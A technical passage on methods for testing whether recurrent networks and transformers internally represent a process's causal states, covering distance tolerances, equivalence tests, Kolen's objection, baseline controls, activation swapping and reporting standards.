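According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, a major drawback of fixing the resolution in advance is that the quality of the extracted automaton depends heavily on the resolution chosen. The alternative is to try many tolerances and look for a range over which the number of groups stays the same.

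Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, used this idea to test whether a network behaves like a finite automaton. They trained recurrent networks with two hidden units on Tomita's seven sets of strings. They then rounded the hidden vectors to the nearest point on a grid and used Hopcroft's algorithm to combine grid points that behave alike, once with a coarse grid and once with a fine one.

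| Training set | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in Tomita's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 epochs | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 epochs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, after 200 epochs | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

All seven networks learned to classify their training strings correctly. When they first did so, the number of states still grew with the resolution in five of them. After more training, it stopped growing in two of those five. Between epochs 371 and 372, the fourth network's weights changed by only 0.004, but its number of states on the fine grid fell from 2,564 to 4.

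In the fifth network, the coarse grid gave too many states. The hidden vectors had no visible clusters, so looking for a gap would probably have failed. Blair and Pollack regard agreement between the two grids as strong evidence of a finite automaton, but not proof.

With a distance tolerance, the researcher can increase ε_a in small steps from the noise floor and record the number of groups and their members at each step. The number alone isn't enough, because one group can split while two others merge, leaving the count unchanged. If the groups stay the same over a wide range of ε_a, called a plateau, the grouping doesn't depend on a finely tuned threshold, but it may still differ from the causal states. For example, the seven-group network for the XOR process could have a long plateau. A network that represents the beliefs of Mess3 faithfully should have no plateau, because smaller tolerances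 keep revealing more groups.

In a recurrent network, one can choose the activation tolerance ε_a by replacing the hidden vector after history u with the one after history v, feeding in the same continuation and measuring how much the forecasts change. The tolerance should be small enough that replacing a vector with another within ε_a of it never changes the forecasts by more than ε_f.

This rule gives only an upper limit, because some large differences have no effect on predictions. In the seven-group network, replacing the activation for 00 with the one for 11 changes no forecast, but the same-future test should still count the two as different. In a transformer, replacing the activation at one position leaves the earlier positions unchanged, so a small effect doesn't show that the two histories are interchangeable. (Replacements can also test whether the network uses a distinction, which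 is a separate question.)

### Scale, whitening and dimension

A tolerance such as 0.1 has no fixed meaning. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes every distance between those activations ten times as large without changing the network's behaviour. ε_a is therefore better stated relative to a typical distance, such as the average distance between the tested activations.

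Units that vary widely can dominate the distance between activations. If one unit varies between −50 and 50 and another separates S0 from S1 by moving between −0.5 and 0.5, the second has almost no influence. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation corrects this. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, not just along individual units, but this gives directions that contain only rounding error as much weight as informative ones.

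Whitening can remove all the information from the distances. With the 51 short histories of the marked XOR process and a layer of 64 units, whitening normally places every two activations exactly 10 apart, whatever the network has learned. Scaling by the variation between repeated runs avoids this, and a distance of 1 then means one standard deviation of noise. Scaling by the variation within each causal state would be a mistake here, because it would shrink the splits that the same-future test is supposed to find.

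The number of units matters too, because noise adds up across them. If each of d units has independent noise with standard deviation σ, two runs of the same history are about σ√(2d) apart. For σ = 0.05, this distance is 0.57 with 64 units and 4.5 with 4,096. A tolerance that works for the smaller layer would therefore be far too strict for the larger one.

Real differences are also harder to detect in a large layer. Suppose two causal states are 1 apart in a single direction. With the noise above, this difference doubles the measured distance in 64 dimensions, from 0.57 to 1.15, but raises it by only 2.4% in 4,096 dimensions. Averaging the activations over repeated runs of each history reduces the noise.

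### Why finding no difference does not show sameness

A statistical test may miss a difference because there is too little data. Suppose the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.5 after one history and 0.6 after another, and each history occurs 50 times. A test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. Someone who merged histories whenever the test found no difference would usually merge these two.

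In an equivalence test, the researcher sets a margin in advance and calls two histories the same only if the data rule out a larger difference. The usual method is to check that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus the margin. This keeps the risk of wrongly calling two histories the same to about 5%.

With 50 observations of each history, the confidence interval extends about 0.16 on either side of the estimated difference, so the data can't show that the two probabilities are within 0.05 of each other. If both probabilities are 0.5, about 1,700 observations of each history give an 80% chance of showing this.

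The same approach works for activation distances, with ε_a as the margin. Two kinds of history count as the same if the whole interval for their distance is below ε_a, as different if it is all above, and as undecided otherwise. As with RSA, the interval should come from resampling histories rather than pairs. The median distance can be small even when a minority of pairs are far apart, so claiming that nearly all pairs are close requires an upper limit on a high percentile, such as the 95th.

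### A procedure for labelling mismatches

These steps use the activation distance, the difference in futures and the stability of the result to label each mismatch as a wrong merge, a refinement or noise:

1. Choose the horizon, ε_f and ε_a before running the tests, and check that ε_a is above the noise floor.
2. Sort the histories into kinds, such as those whose current block begins with 00. For every two kinds, calculate the difference in futures and a 90% interval for the median activation distance.
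3. If the futures differ by more than ε_f but the interval is entirely below ε_a, mark a possible wrong merge. If the futures differ by at most ε_f but the interval is entirely above ε_a, mark a possible refinement. If the interval includes ε_a, collect more histories.
4. Repeat the measurement on fresh histories. If the result doesn't hold up, or the interval still includes ε_a, label the mismatch as noise.
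5. Repeat the test on networks trained from other random seeds. A mismatch that persists on fresh histories but is rare across seeds is a real property of that network, but not a regular result of training.

The following example uses invented distances for the last layer of a transformer trained on the marked XOR process. The noise floor is 0.02, ε_a is 0.10, and ε_f is 0.25 over the next two symbols. The second-to-last column gives the number of seeds, out of ten, with the same mismatch or match, and the last column gives the final label.

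| Current block so far | Causal states | Difference in futures | Median distance (90% interval) | With fresh histories | Seeds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | S0 and S1 | 1 | 0.05 (0.04–0.06) | 0.05 (0.04–0.06) | 9 | wrong merge |
| 00 or 11 | T0 | 0 | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.61 (0.57–0.65) | 10 | refinement |
| 01 or 10 | T1 | 0 | 0.13 (0.11–0.15) | 0.09 (0.07–0.12) | 4 | noise |
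| just ended in 0 or in 1 | S | 0 | 0.24 (0.21–0.27) | 0.23 (0.20–0.26) | 2 | refinement, in this network |
| 00 or 10 | T0 and T1 | 1 | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 0.98 (0.94–1.02) | 10 | match |

The first sample for 01 and 10 would have counted as a refinement on its own, but the second sample didn't reproduce the difference. "Noise" means that there is no reproducible mismatch, so the two activations may still differ.

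The wrong merge depends on the tolerance. With ε_a = 0.03, which is still above the noise floor, the distance of 0.05 between S0 and S1 would count as a difference, and the first row would be a match. Reporting the labels for several tolerances therefore makes sense. Since the wrong merge is in the last layer, one should also test the earlier layers before concluding that the network has lost the distinction.

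Seeds can affect the extracted states even when the networks are accurate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) trained ten recurrent networks per grammar from random initial hidden states and extracted automata 130 times per grammar, with different numbers of clusters. Using enough clusters could offset the effect of the initial states.

### Kolen's objection

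The main objection to any tolerance is that small differences between activations may grow as the network processes more input. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that extracting finite automata from recurrent networks can produce states that the networks don't have. He treats two states as the same only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs, which is the deterministic counterpart of the definition of a causal state. Two activation vectors can be close without meeting this condition.

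Kolen demonstrated the problem with a recurrent network that has three tanh units and no input. The network outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The ball stretched in one direction after one step, and at the seventh step the points first fell on both sides of the boundary between A and B. By step 50 they had spread over the whole region in which the network operates.

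If the tolerance had been large enough to merge the ball into one state, the extracted automaton would therefore have given correct outputs for six steps and then failed. A smaller ball only delays the failure, because distances grow exponentially. If they double at every step, reducing the tolerance by a factor of 1,000 delays it by only about ten steps. The automaton would also appear random, because the same state and input could lead to several next states, although the network is deterministic.

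Kolen also argues that the observer's choice of regions can change how complex a system appears. He considered a point that moves around a circle at constant speed and is sampled at regular intervals. If the observer records only "left" or "right", the sequences from points with many different speeds form a context-free language, which requires more memory than any finite automaton has. With three regions, the language becomes context-sensitive, a more complex class.

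For partition matching, the first argument is more serious. If the network stores a distinction in a tiny difference and enlarges it later, a tolerance could make the test report a wrong merge that the network didn't make. A tolerance could also produce a false match if the groups correspond to the causal states for the tested histories but split on longer ones. The second argument is weaker because the reference partition comes from the process and doesn't depend on the observer's choice of regions. That choice still affects the activation partition, so the researcher should fix the rule for making it before comparing the two partitions.

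### Contracting dynamics and longer tests

Kolen's example depends on differences growing, but networks that compute reliably tend to shrink them. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the smallest machine that performs it. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* gives the version for robust computation, in which the states correspond to separate regions of non-zero volume.

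The same page gives two conditions: from every point in a region, a given symbol must lead into the single region that the automaton specifies, and the output must be correct throughout the region. If these conditions hold, an error that stays inside a region can never change a later output, however long the input, so it is enough to check one step for every region and symbol. Researchers can usually check only a sample of points, so the result is evidence rather than proof.

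Casey's theorem applies only to networks that perform a finite-state computation. Five of Blair and Pollack's seven networks showed no sign of doing so when they first fitted their training data, so good performance on the training set does not rule out Kolen's problem.

Noise limits a network's ability to use tiny differences in its activations. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1996) proves that arbitrarily small noise reduces analog computing models to the power of finite automata. Casey had drawn a similar conclusion for recurrent networks, but the proof contained a technical error that the later note *Correction to Proof* addresses. These results make a tolerance near the noise level more reasonable for a noisy network, but they don't determine how large the tolerance should be.

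Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested stability in the networks they had trained with noise. They moved the hidden vectors away from their cluster centres by adding random noise at levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, then fed in every five-symbol string, starting from each cluster. The spread around the expected centres fell almost to zero within a few steps, even when the noise had pushed some units outside their normal range of −1 to 1.

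The networks also stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million symbols, after training on strings of at most 100. A standard LSTM began to fail on one of the Tomita languages after about 300,000 symbols. This answers Kolen's objection well for networks of this kind. But these networks' active units stay near +1 or −1, where tanh is nearly flat and absorbs small changes, so networks with ordinary training may be less stable.

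For any recurrent network, one can take two activations within ε_a of each other, feed the network the same continuation from each, and track the distance between them. Treating them as one state is reasonable if the distance shrinks, but the tolerance is too large if the distance grows and the forecasts separate. The continuations have to be long enough, since a six-step test would have missed the problem with Kolen's ball.

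The objection applies less directly to transformers, which don't repeatedly update one hidden vector. Kolen accepted clustering for feed-forward networks, arguing that each layer keeps neighbouring points together. But a later layer can enlarge a small difference from an earlier one, so it is worth checking how distances between the same pairs of points change from layer to layer.

### When small errors preserve the causal states

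A trained network's forecasts are never exactly right, so its own causal states may not resemble those of the process. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a condition under which they do. Its theorem also covers systems that receive inputs, but the argument is simplest without them.

Let Δ be the smallest distance between the futures of any two causal states of the true process. Let η be the largest distance between the true future and the model's forecast after any possible history. If η is below both Δ/2 and 1, every causal state of the model lies inside a single causal state of the process.

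The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose the model gives the same forecast after u and v. The true future after each history is within η of that forecast, so the two true futures are at most 2η apart. This is less than Δ, so u and v must belong to the same true causal state. The model's partition is therefore the reference partition or a refinement of it. Cifuentes also shows that, once the model's states are mapped onto the true ones, the probabilities of the next symbol and next state are wrong by at most η.

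One of the paper's examples is a three-state process with Δ = 1/6, so the theorem covers errors below 1/12. The error in that example is only in the starting probabilities and disappears once the observer has seen a symbol.

The theorem's conditions are too strict for most trained networks. The distance covers futures of every length, so a small error that recurs at every step can push it to its maximum of 1. The distance is also 1 by definition if the model allows any history that the process rules out. A network with a softmax output gives every symbol nonzero probability, so its distance from the XOR process is always 1.

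The triangle inequality still helps if we fix the horizon and consider only histories that can occur. For the next two symbols of the marked XOR process, Δ is 1/2. Suppose the network's forecasts are always within 0.05 of the correct ones, and the forecasts after u and v are within ε_f of each other. The true futures then differ by at most 0.1 + ε_f, so any ε_f below 0.4 rules out a wrong merge. This argument covers only forecasts, so we still need a separate check, such as replacing one activation with another, that nearby activations lead to similar forecasts.

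η needs to cover every history, including rare ones. Cifuentes constructs a series of models whose overall distance from a process, 2⁻ⁿ, shrinks towards zero as n grows, but any mapping from such a model's causal states to the true ones gets some one-step probabilities wrong by at least 1/2. The model and the process behave very differently after one history, but that history becomes so rare that it hardly affects the overall distance. Training loss also gives rare histories little weight, so a network can have an almost perfect loss and still have the wrong causal states after them.

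Errors also accumulate when one model approximates another. If the one-step error is at most ε and each further step counts γ times as much as the one before, the total difference in forecasts is at most ε/(1 − γ)². This bound is 4ε for γ = 0.5 and 100ε for γ = 0.9. Without discounting, a tiny one-step error can lead to completely different long-run behaviour, as tiny differences did in Kolen's network.

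Minimal linear models, which track a history with a vector and update it by matrix multiplication, are more stable. If such a model can represent a process in finitely many dimensions, small enough changes in the process produce proportionally small changes in the model, regardless of Δ. This favours comparing vectors rather than groups for processes such as Mess3, which has infinitely many causal states but needs only three dimensions in a linear model.

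Unrestricted generators with hidden states lack this stability. Cifuentes gives a process for which no single generator approximates all the others, for any error tolerance below the maximum. This is another reason to use causal states rather than a generator's hidden states as the reference.

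## Controls that show whether a match was learned and is used

A network can score well against the causal states without having learned them. The last few symbols may be enough to identify the state, or random starting weights may already give histories from different states different activations. A researcher who has seen the labels may also have picked the layer, clustering or projection that fit them best. Each of these problems has its own control. Even if a match passes all these controls, the matching activations may not affect the network's output, so researchers also change the activations and measure how the forecasts change.

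### Recent symbols as a baseline

The simplest control repeats the analysis with the last one, two or four symbols in place of the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) includes this comparison in its definition of a learned representation, which requires that no equally simple function of the input give the same result. A linear readout of the activations should therefore be compared with a linear readout of the symbols.

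In the marked XOR process, the latest symbol already separates S0 from S1, so T0 and T1 are a better test. A linear readout of the block's two bits can distinguish T0 from T1 in at most three of the four cases.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, used a more elaborate version of this baseline. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 small generators. Linear regression recovered the belief states from the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. They then gave the models sequences in which each symbol depended only on the one before it, or on nothing, and measured how well the activations predicted the belief implied by the last k symbols. The fit was still good for three of the four families of generators. It was usually better with the original sequences once k was large enough, and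 that difference is stronger evidence than the high R².

Another control was to predict the beliefs from the true next-symbol probabilities. For two families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than these probabilities did, so the activations contained information beyond the next symbol. The comparison can't show this for Mess3, because each belief is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities.

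### Untrained networks and matched training data

An untrained network can pass a test that the recent symbols alone fail. For example, random nonlinear units usually map the four pairs of bits in the XOR process to four vectors from which a linear readout can compute the XOR. If the different-future test compares activations for exact equality, a standard transformer passes it even before training.

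In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on eight-symbol sequences from pairs of machines that respond to each other. In one arrangement, linear regression recovered the beliefs about both machines with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 afterwards. With shuffled labels, the R² stayed near zero both before and after training. Someone who had used only the shuffled control could therefore have credited training with a fit that came mostly from the input and the architecture. Training still reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280.

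*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose uncorrected analysis found "activity" in a dead fish.) The researcher runs the whole analysis on B networks with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A comparison with 20 random networks cannot give a p-value below 0.048, and one with 100 cannot give a p-value below 0.0099. In one example, linear classifiers identified the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT much better than chance, but at no layer did they do significantly better than on 100 randomised copies. Another test randomised the later layers of a small language model but kept its trained word embeddings, which already predicted the location of named places with an R² of about 0.45. That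 test therefore measured what the later layers added. Researchers should say which weights they randomised, because that determines what the test measures.

Training a second network on slightly different data is a stricter control. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write text while steering it towards one of eight unrelated features. The active feature changed over time, moving only between neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text encoded the ideal observer's beliefs about the active feature with an R² of 0.49. A control transformer, trained on text in which the feature could jump to any other feature, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Only the difference of 0.08 can reflect what the first transformer learned about the ring. This difference disappeared before the first switch, where having learned the ring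 is no help.

For the XOR process, the equivalent control is a network trained on blocks of three independent fair bits. Its inputs have the same symbols and block positions, but computing the XOR doesn't improve its predictions. If it groups histories into T0 and T1 as accurately as the main network does, the main network's match isn't evidence that it learned the rule.

### Keeping choices separate from the score

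Suppose a researcher tries eight cluster counts on each of 12 layers, and each of the 96 combinations has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. If the combinations were independent, at least one would look significant 99% of the time. Real combinations are correlated, which lowers that figure, but the best of the 96 scores still overstates the match.

The researcher fits the clusters or projection on one set of sequences, chooses the layer and the number of clusters on a second, and calculates the final score on a third. Splitting by sequence is safer than splitting by position, because neighbouring positions share most of their history. Balcells and colleagues fitted and tested their regressions at random positions of the same sequence, then checked the results with separate blocks and separate sequences. Both checks gave a similar R² except for some generators in one family.

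Shuffled labels test whether the method could have fitted almost any set of labels. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) permutes the belief labels in the training data, refits the regression with the same settings, and scores it on test data with the correct labels. If the researcher chose the best layer for the real labels, they should also choose the best layer for each shuffle, so that the best real score is compared with the best shuffled scores.

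In Jerpelea's study, the average activations of the eight features at first formed a ring in the correct order when plotted along their two main directions of variation. The ring disappeared from the plot when Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch. Just after a switch, an activation can still contain traces of the previous feature, which is always a neighbour of the current one. Averaging mixes in these traces, which can be enough to produce a ring.

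Jerpelea then searched for a plane in which the averages formed a ring. Such a search uses the labels and might succeed for any ordering, so Jerpelea repeated it for all 2,520 orderings of the eight features. The true order fitted best, which would happen by chance about 0.04% of the time. In both control networks, the true order ranked near the middle.

### The Markovian Circuit Tracing study

X combined most of these controls in a study of small transformers. The generators all had four hidden states, six symbols and the same probabilities for moving between states. They differed only in how likely each state was to emit each symbol. The first state emitted its most common symbol with probability 0.78 under easy observability, 0.45 under medium and 0.24 under hard, so the symbols revealed progressively less about the state.

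X trained five two-layer transformers at each level, 15 in all, on 1,200 sequences of 40 symbols. Training stopped when the loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the exact Bayesian predictor's loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and all 15 networks reached this point. Activations came from another 800 sequences, with 60% for fitting, 20% for selection and 20% for the final scores. X used only the fitting sequences to fit four k-means clusters and match them to the hidden states with the Hungarian algorithm.

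The main score is a transition error. If T_ij is the true probability of moving from state i to state j, and T̂_ij is the observed share of moves from cluster i to cluster j, then

transition error = (1/4) × Σ_i Σ_j T_ij ln(T_ij / T̂_ij)

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. If every cluster were followed by each of the four equally often, the error would be about 0.37.

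| Observability | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled cluster labels | Random labels | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 | 1.032 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.964 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 | 0.779 |

With easy observability, the trained transformer's error is low, but the untrained transformer's error differs from it by less than 0.006, which is not significant across the five seeds (p = 0.32). The latest symbol gives a lot of information about the current state here, and even an untrained transformer's activation contains that symbol.

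Medium observability gives the best evidence of learning. Training reduced the error by 0.049 on average (p = 0.0086), but the untrained networks already had a much lower error than the random labels, and training accounts for only about a third of the total improvement. With hard observability, the trained networks did no better than the controls.

The last column is a poor baseline because it is far worse than random labels, so beating it means little. K-means probably groups windows of four symbols in ways that have little to do with the hidden states. When X instead used a linear readout to predict the Bayesian beliefs from the same four symbols, the symbols matched or beat the trained activations at every level of observability. Under medium observability, the KL error was 0.011 for the symbols and 0.025 for the activations. A baseline should therefore use a readout that suits it.

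X repeated the experiment with different probabilities of moving between states. The trained error again rose from easy to hard (0.158, 0.324, 0.466), and the error with random labels was 0.408.

### Swapping and forcing activations

To check whether the clusters matter to the forecast, X replaced the activation for one sequence with the activation for another, taken from either the same cluster or a different one. If the clusters group sequences that the network treats alike, swaps within a cluster should change the forecast less than swaps between clusters.

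In the forcing test, X instead replaced the activation at position 12 with the average activation of a cluster. This should move the output towards the symbol probabilities of the hidden state assigned to that cluster. As a control, X used the average of a wrong cluster. All results below are KL divergences. The swap columns give the change in the forecast, and the forcing columns give its distance from the target.

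| Observability | Swap, same cluster | Swap, different cluster | Forcing, no change | Forcing, right cluster | Forcing, wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0087 | 0.2356 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.0073 | 0.0795 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

Under easy observability, a different-cluster swap changed the forecast 27 times as much as a same-cluster swap, and forcing with the right cluster more than halved the distance from the target. Both effects were smaller but still clear under medium observability. Under hard observability, the right and wrong clusters worked equally well in the forcing test. The gap between the two kinds of swap was only 0.002, although it was positive for all five seeds.

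These absolute gaps exaggerate the decline. The symbol probabilities of the first two hidden states are 2.5 nats apart under easy observability but only 0.07 nats apart under hard observability, so even a network that distinguished the states perfectly would show much smaller effects in the hard case. The different-cluster swaps still had three times the effect of the same-cluster swaps.

Part of the swap gap would probably appear in any network. K-means groups nearby activations, so a same-cluster swap usually changes the activation less, which tends to affect the output less. A fairer comparison would use same-cluster and different-cluster pairs that are equally far apart. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) adds that replacing a whole activation can transfer several properties at once. Each donor sequence should therefore match the original sequence in length and latest symbol, where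 the process allows it.

The layer where activations are swapped also matters. X appears to have swapped them after the last layer, where a change can affect only the next-symbol forecast. In the XOR process, swapping S0 and S1 there would have no effect, even if earlier layers represented the two states differently. This problem doesn't arise for X's generators, because different beliefs always give different next-symbol probabilities. For other processes, the test has to swap activations in an earlier layer and measure forecasts several symbols ahead.

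### Why the target is partly to blame

X compares activations with the generator's hidden state, which the history doesn't determine. The activation at each position also comes before the symbol that the current state emits. Even an observer who knew the previous hidden state would identify the current one only 62% of the time.

The fourth state is the clearest example. Every state is at least as likely to lead to the second state as to the fourth, so no history makes the fourth state more probable than the second. The fourth state's probability never exceeds 1/4, but the Hungarian algorithm still has to assign it one of the four clusters.

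The forcing test has the same flaw, because its targets include forecasts that a perfect network would never make. Under easy observability, the target for the first hidden state gives its main symbol a probability of 0.78. The best forecast from any history gives that symbol at most 0.555, because no history identifies the state with certainty.

Under hard observability, always guessing the third state, which is the most common, would be right about 37% of the time, compared with 38% for exact Bayesian inference. Since knowing the history barely improves the guess, no network could have recovered the hidden states. These transformers' failure to do so is therefore little evidence of how well they represent what the history does reveal.

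The training target, a loss within 0.02 nats of the Bayesian loss, was also too loose at this level. A calculation from X's published probabilities shows that a constant forecast of the overall symbol frequencies comes within about 0.006 nats of the Bayesian loss. X's hard-observability networks were 0.019 nats above the Bayesian loss on average, so they met the target while predicting worse than the constant forecast. Beliefs were also no easier to read from these networks than from untrained ones. The poor match may reflect networks that had learned very little, as well as an impossible target.

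A better reference would be to apply k-means to the exact Bayesian beliefs and calculate the same transition error. Almost every history in these processes has its own belief, so four clusters can only be a coarse approximation. The comparison would show how well an ideal predictor scores and how much of each network's error comes from the network rather than the clustering.

### Editing beliefs directly

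Ehrlich and colleagues edited beliefs instead of swapping whole activations. They fitted a linear map from beliefs to final-layer activations, then used it to change the network's belief about one of the two machines without changing its belief about the other. For most pairs of machines, the edit closed at least 96% of the gap between the original forecast and the exact Bayesian forecast for the new belief. Half-sized edits gave intermediate forecasts, as expected.

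The edits worked less well when one of the machines was based on the simple nonunifilar source. In one arrangement they closed 74% and 90% of the gap for the two machines. In the other they closed 69% for one machine, but the result for its partner was −41%, so that forecast ended up farther from the target than without any edit. The cause is unknown. Ehrlich and colleagues also found that the directions a regression can use to recover a belief sometimes have little influence on the output, which is why they fitted the map from beliefs to activations and not the reverse.

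Balcells and colleagues planted new beliefs in large language models at the last ten positions of a sequence. Doing this in the last third of the layers moved the forecasts close to those implied by the new beliefs, whereas planting random beliefs did not. But changing a belief usually changes the next-symbol probabilities too, and that change alone could explain the result. Balcells and colleagues also made edits that left the next-symbol probabilities unchanged, and later layers reflected these edits. Whether such edits affect predictions beyond the next symbol is unresolved, and this is the most important case for causal states.

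Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested whether one internal quantity controls two related forecasts. Their sequences consist of blocks that each contain a cause and two effects in random order, each either positive or negative. An effect matches its cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9, then after one positive effect, the cause is positive with probability 0.9 and the other effect is positive with probability 0.82. In 45 small transformers, they found a direction that represented the evidence about the cause. Moving the activation along this direction shifted both forecasts in nearly the proportion that Bayes' rule requires.

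That direction alone would have failed the different-future test, because one positive effect and two positive effects had nearly the same value along it, even though they give different probabilities for the cause. A later normalisation step recovered most of the difference between these probabilities by using the number of effects seen so far, which the network stored in other directions.

Interventions need controls as much as scores do. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allowed any function, however complex, to translate between activations and the states of an algorithm. Randomly initialised language models that couldn't do the task then scored perfectly on a swap test. The translation should therefore be simple and fixed in advance, and the same swaps should fail on untrained networks.

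### What to report

A report of a match between activations and causal states should include:

- the process, the tested histories and their weights, and how the reference partition was calculated
- the layer, the tolerance or number of clusters, and every alternative that the researcher tried
- which sequences served for fitting, for choosing settings and for the final score
- the rates of wrong merges and unnecessary splits, given separately and for each training seed
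- the same scores for recent symbols, untrained networks, shuffled labels and exact Bayesian beliefs
- the network's loss next to the best possible loss and the loss of a constant forecast
- the effect of same-state and different-state swaps, with the layer and the number of future symbols measured
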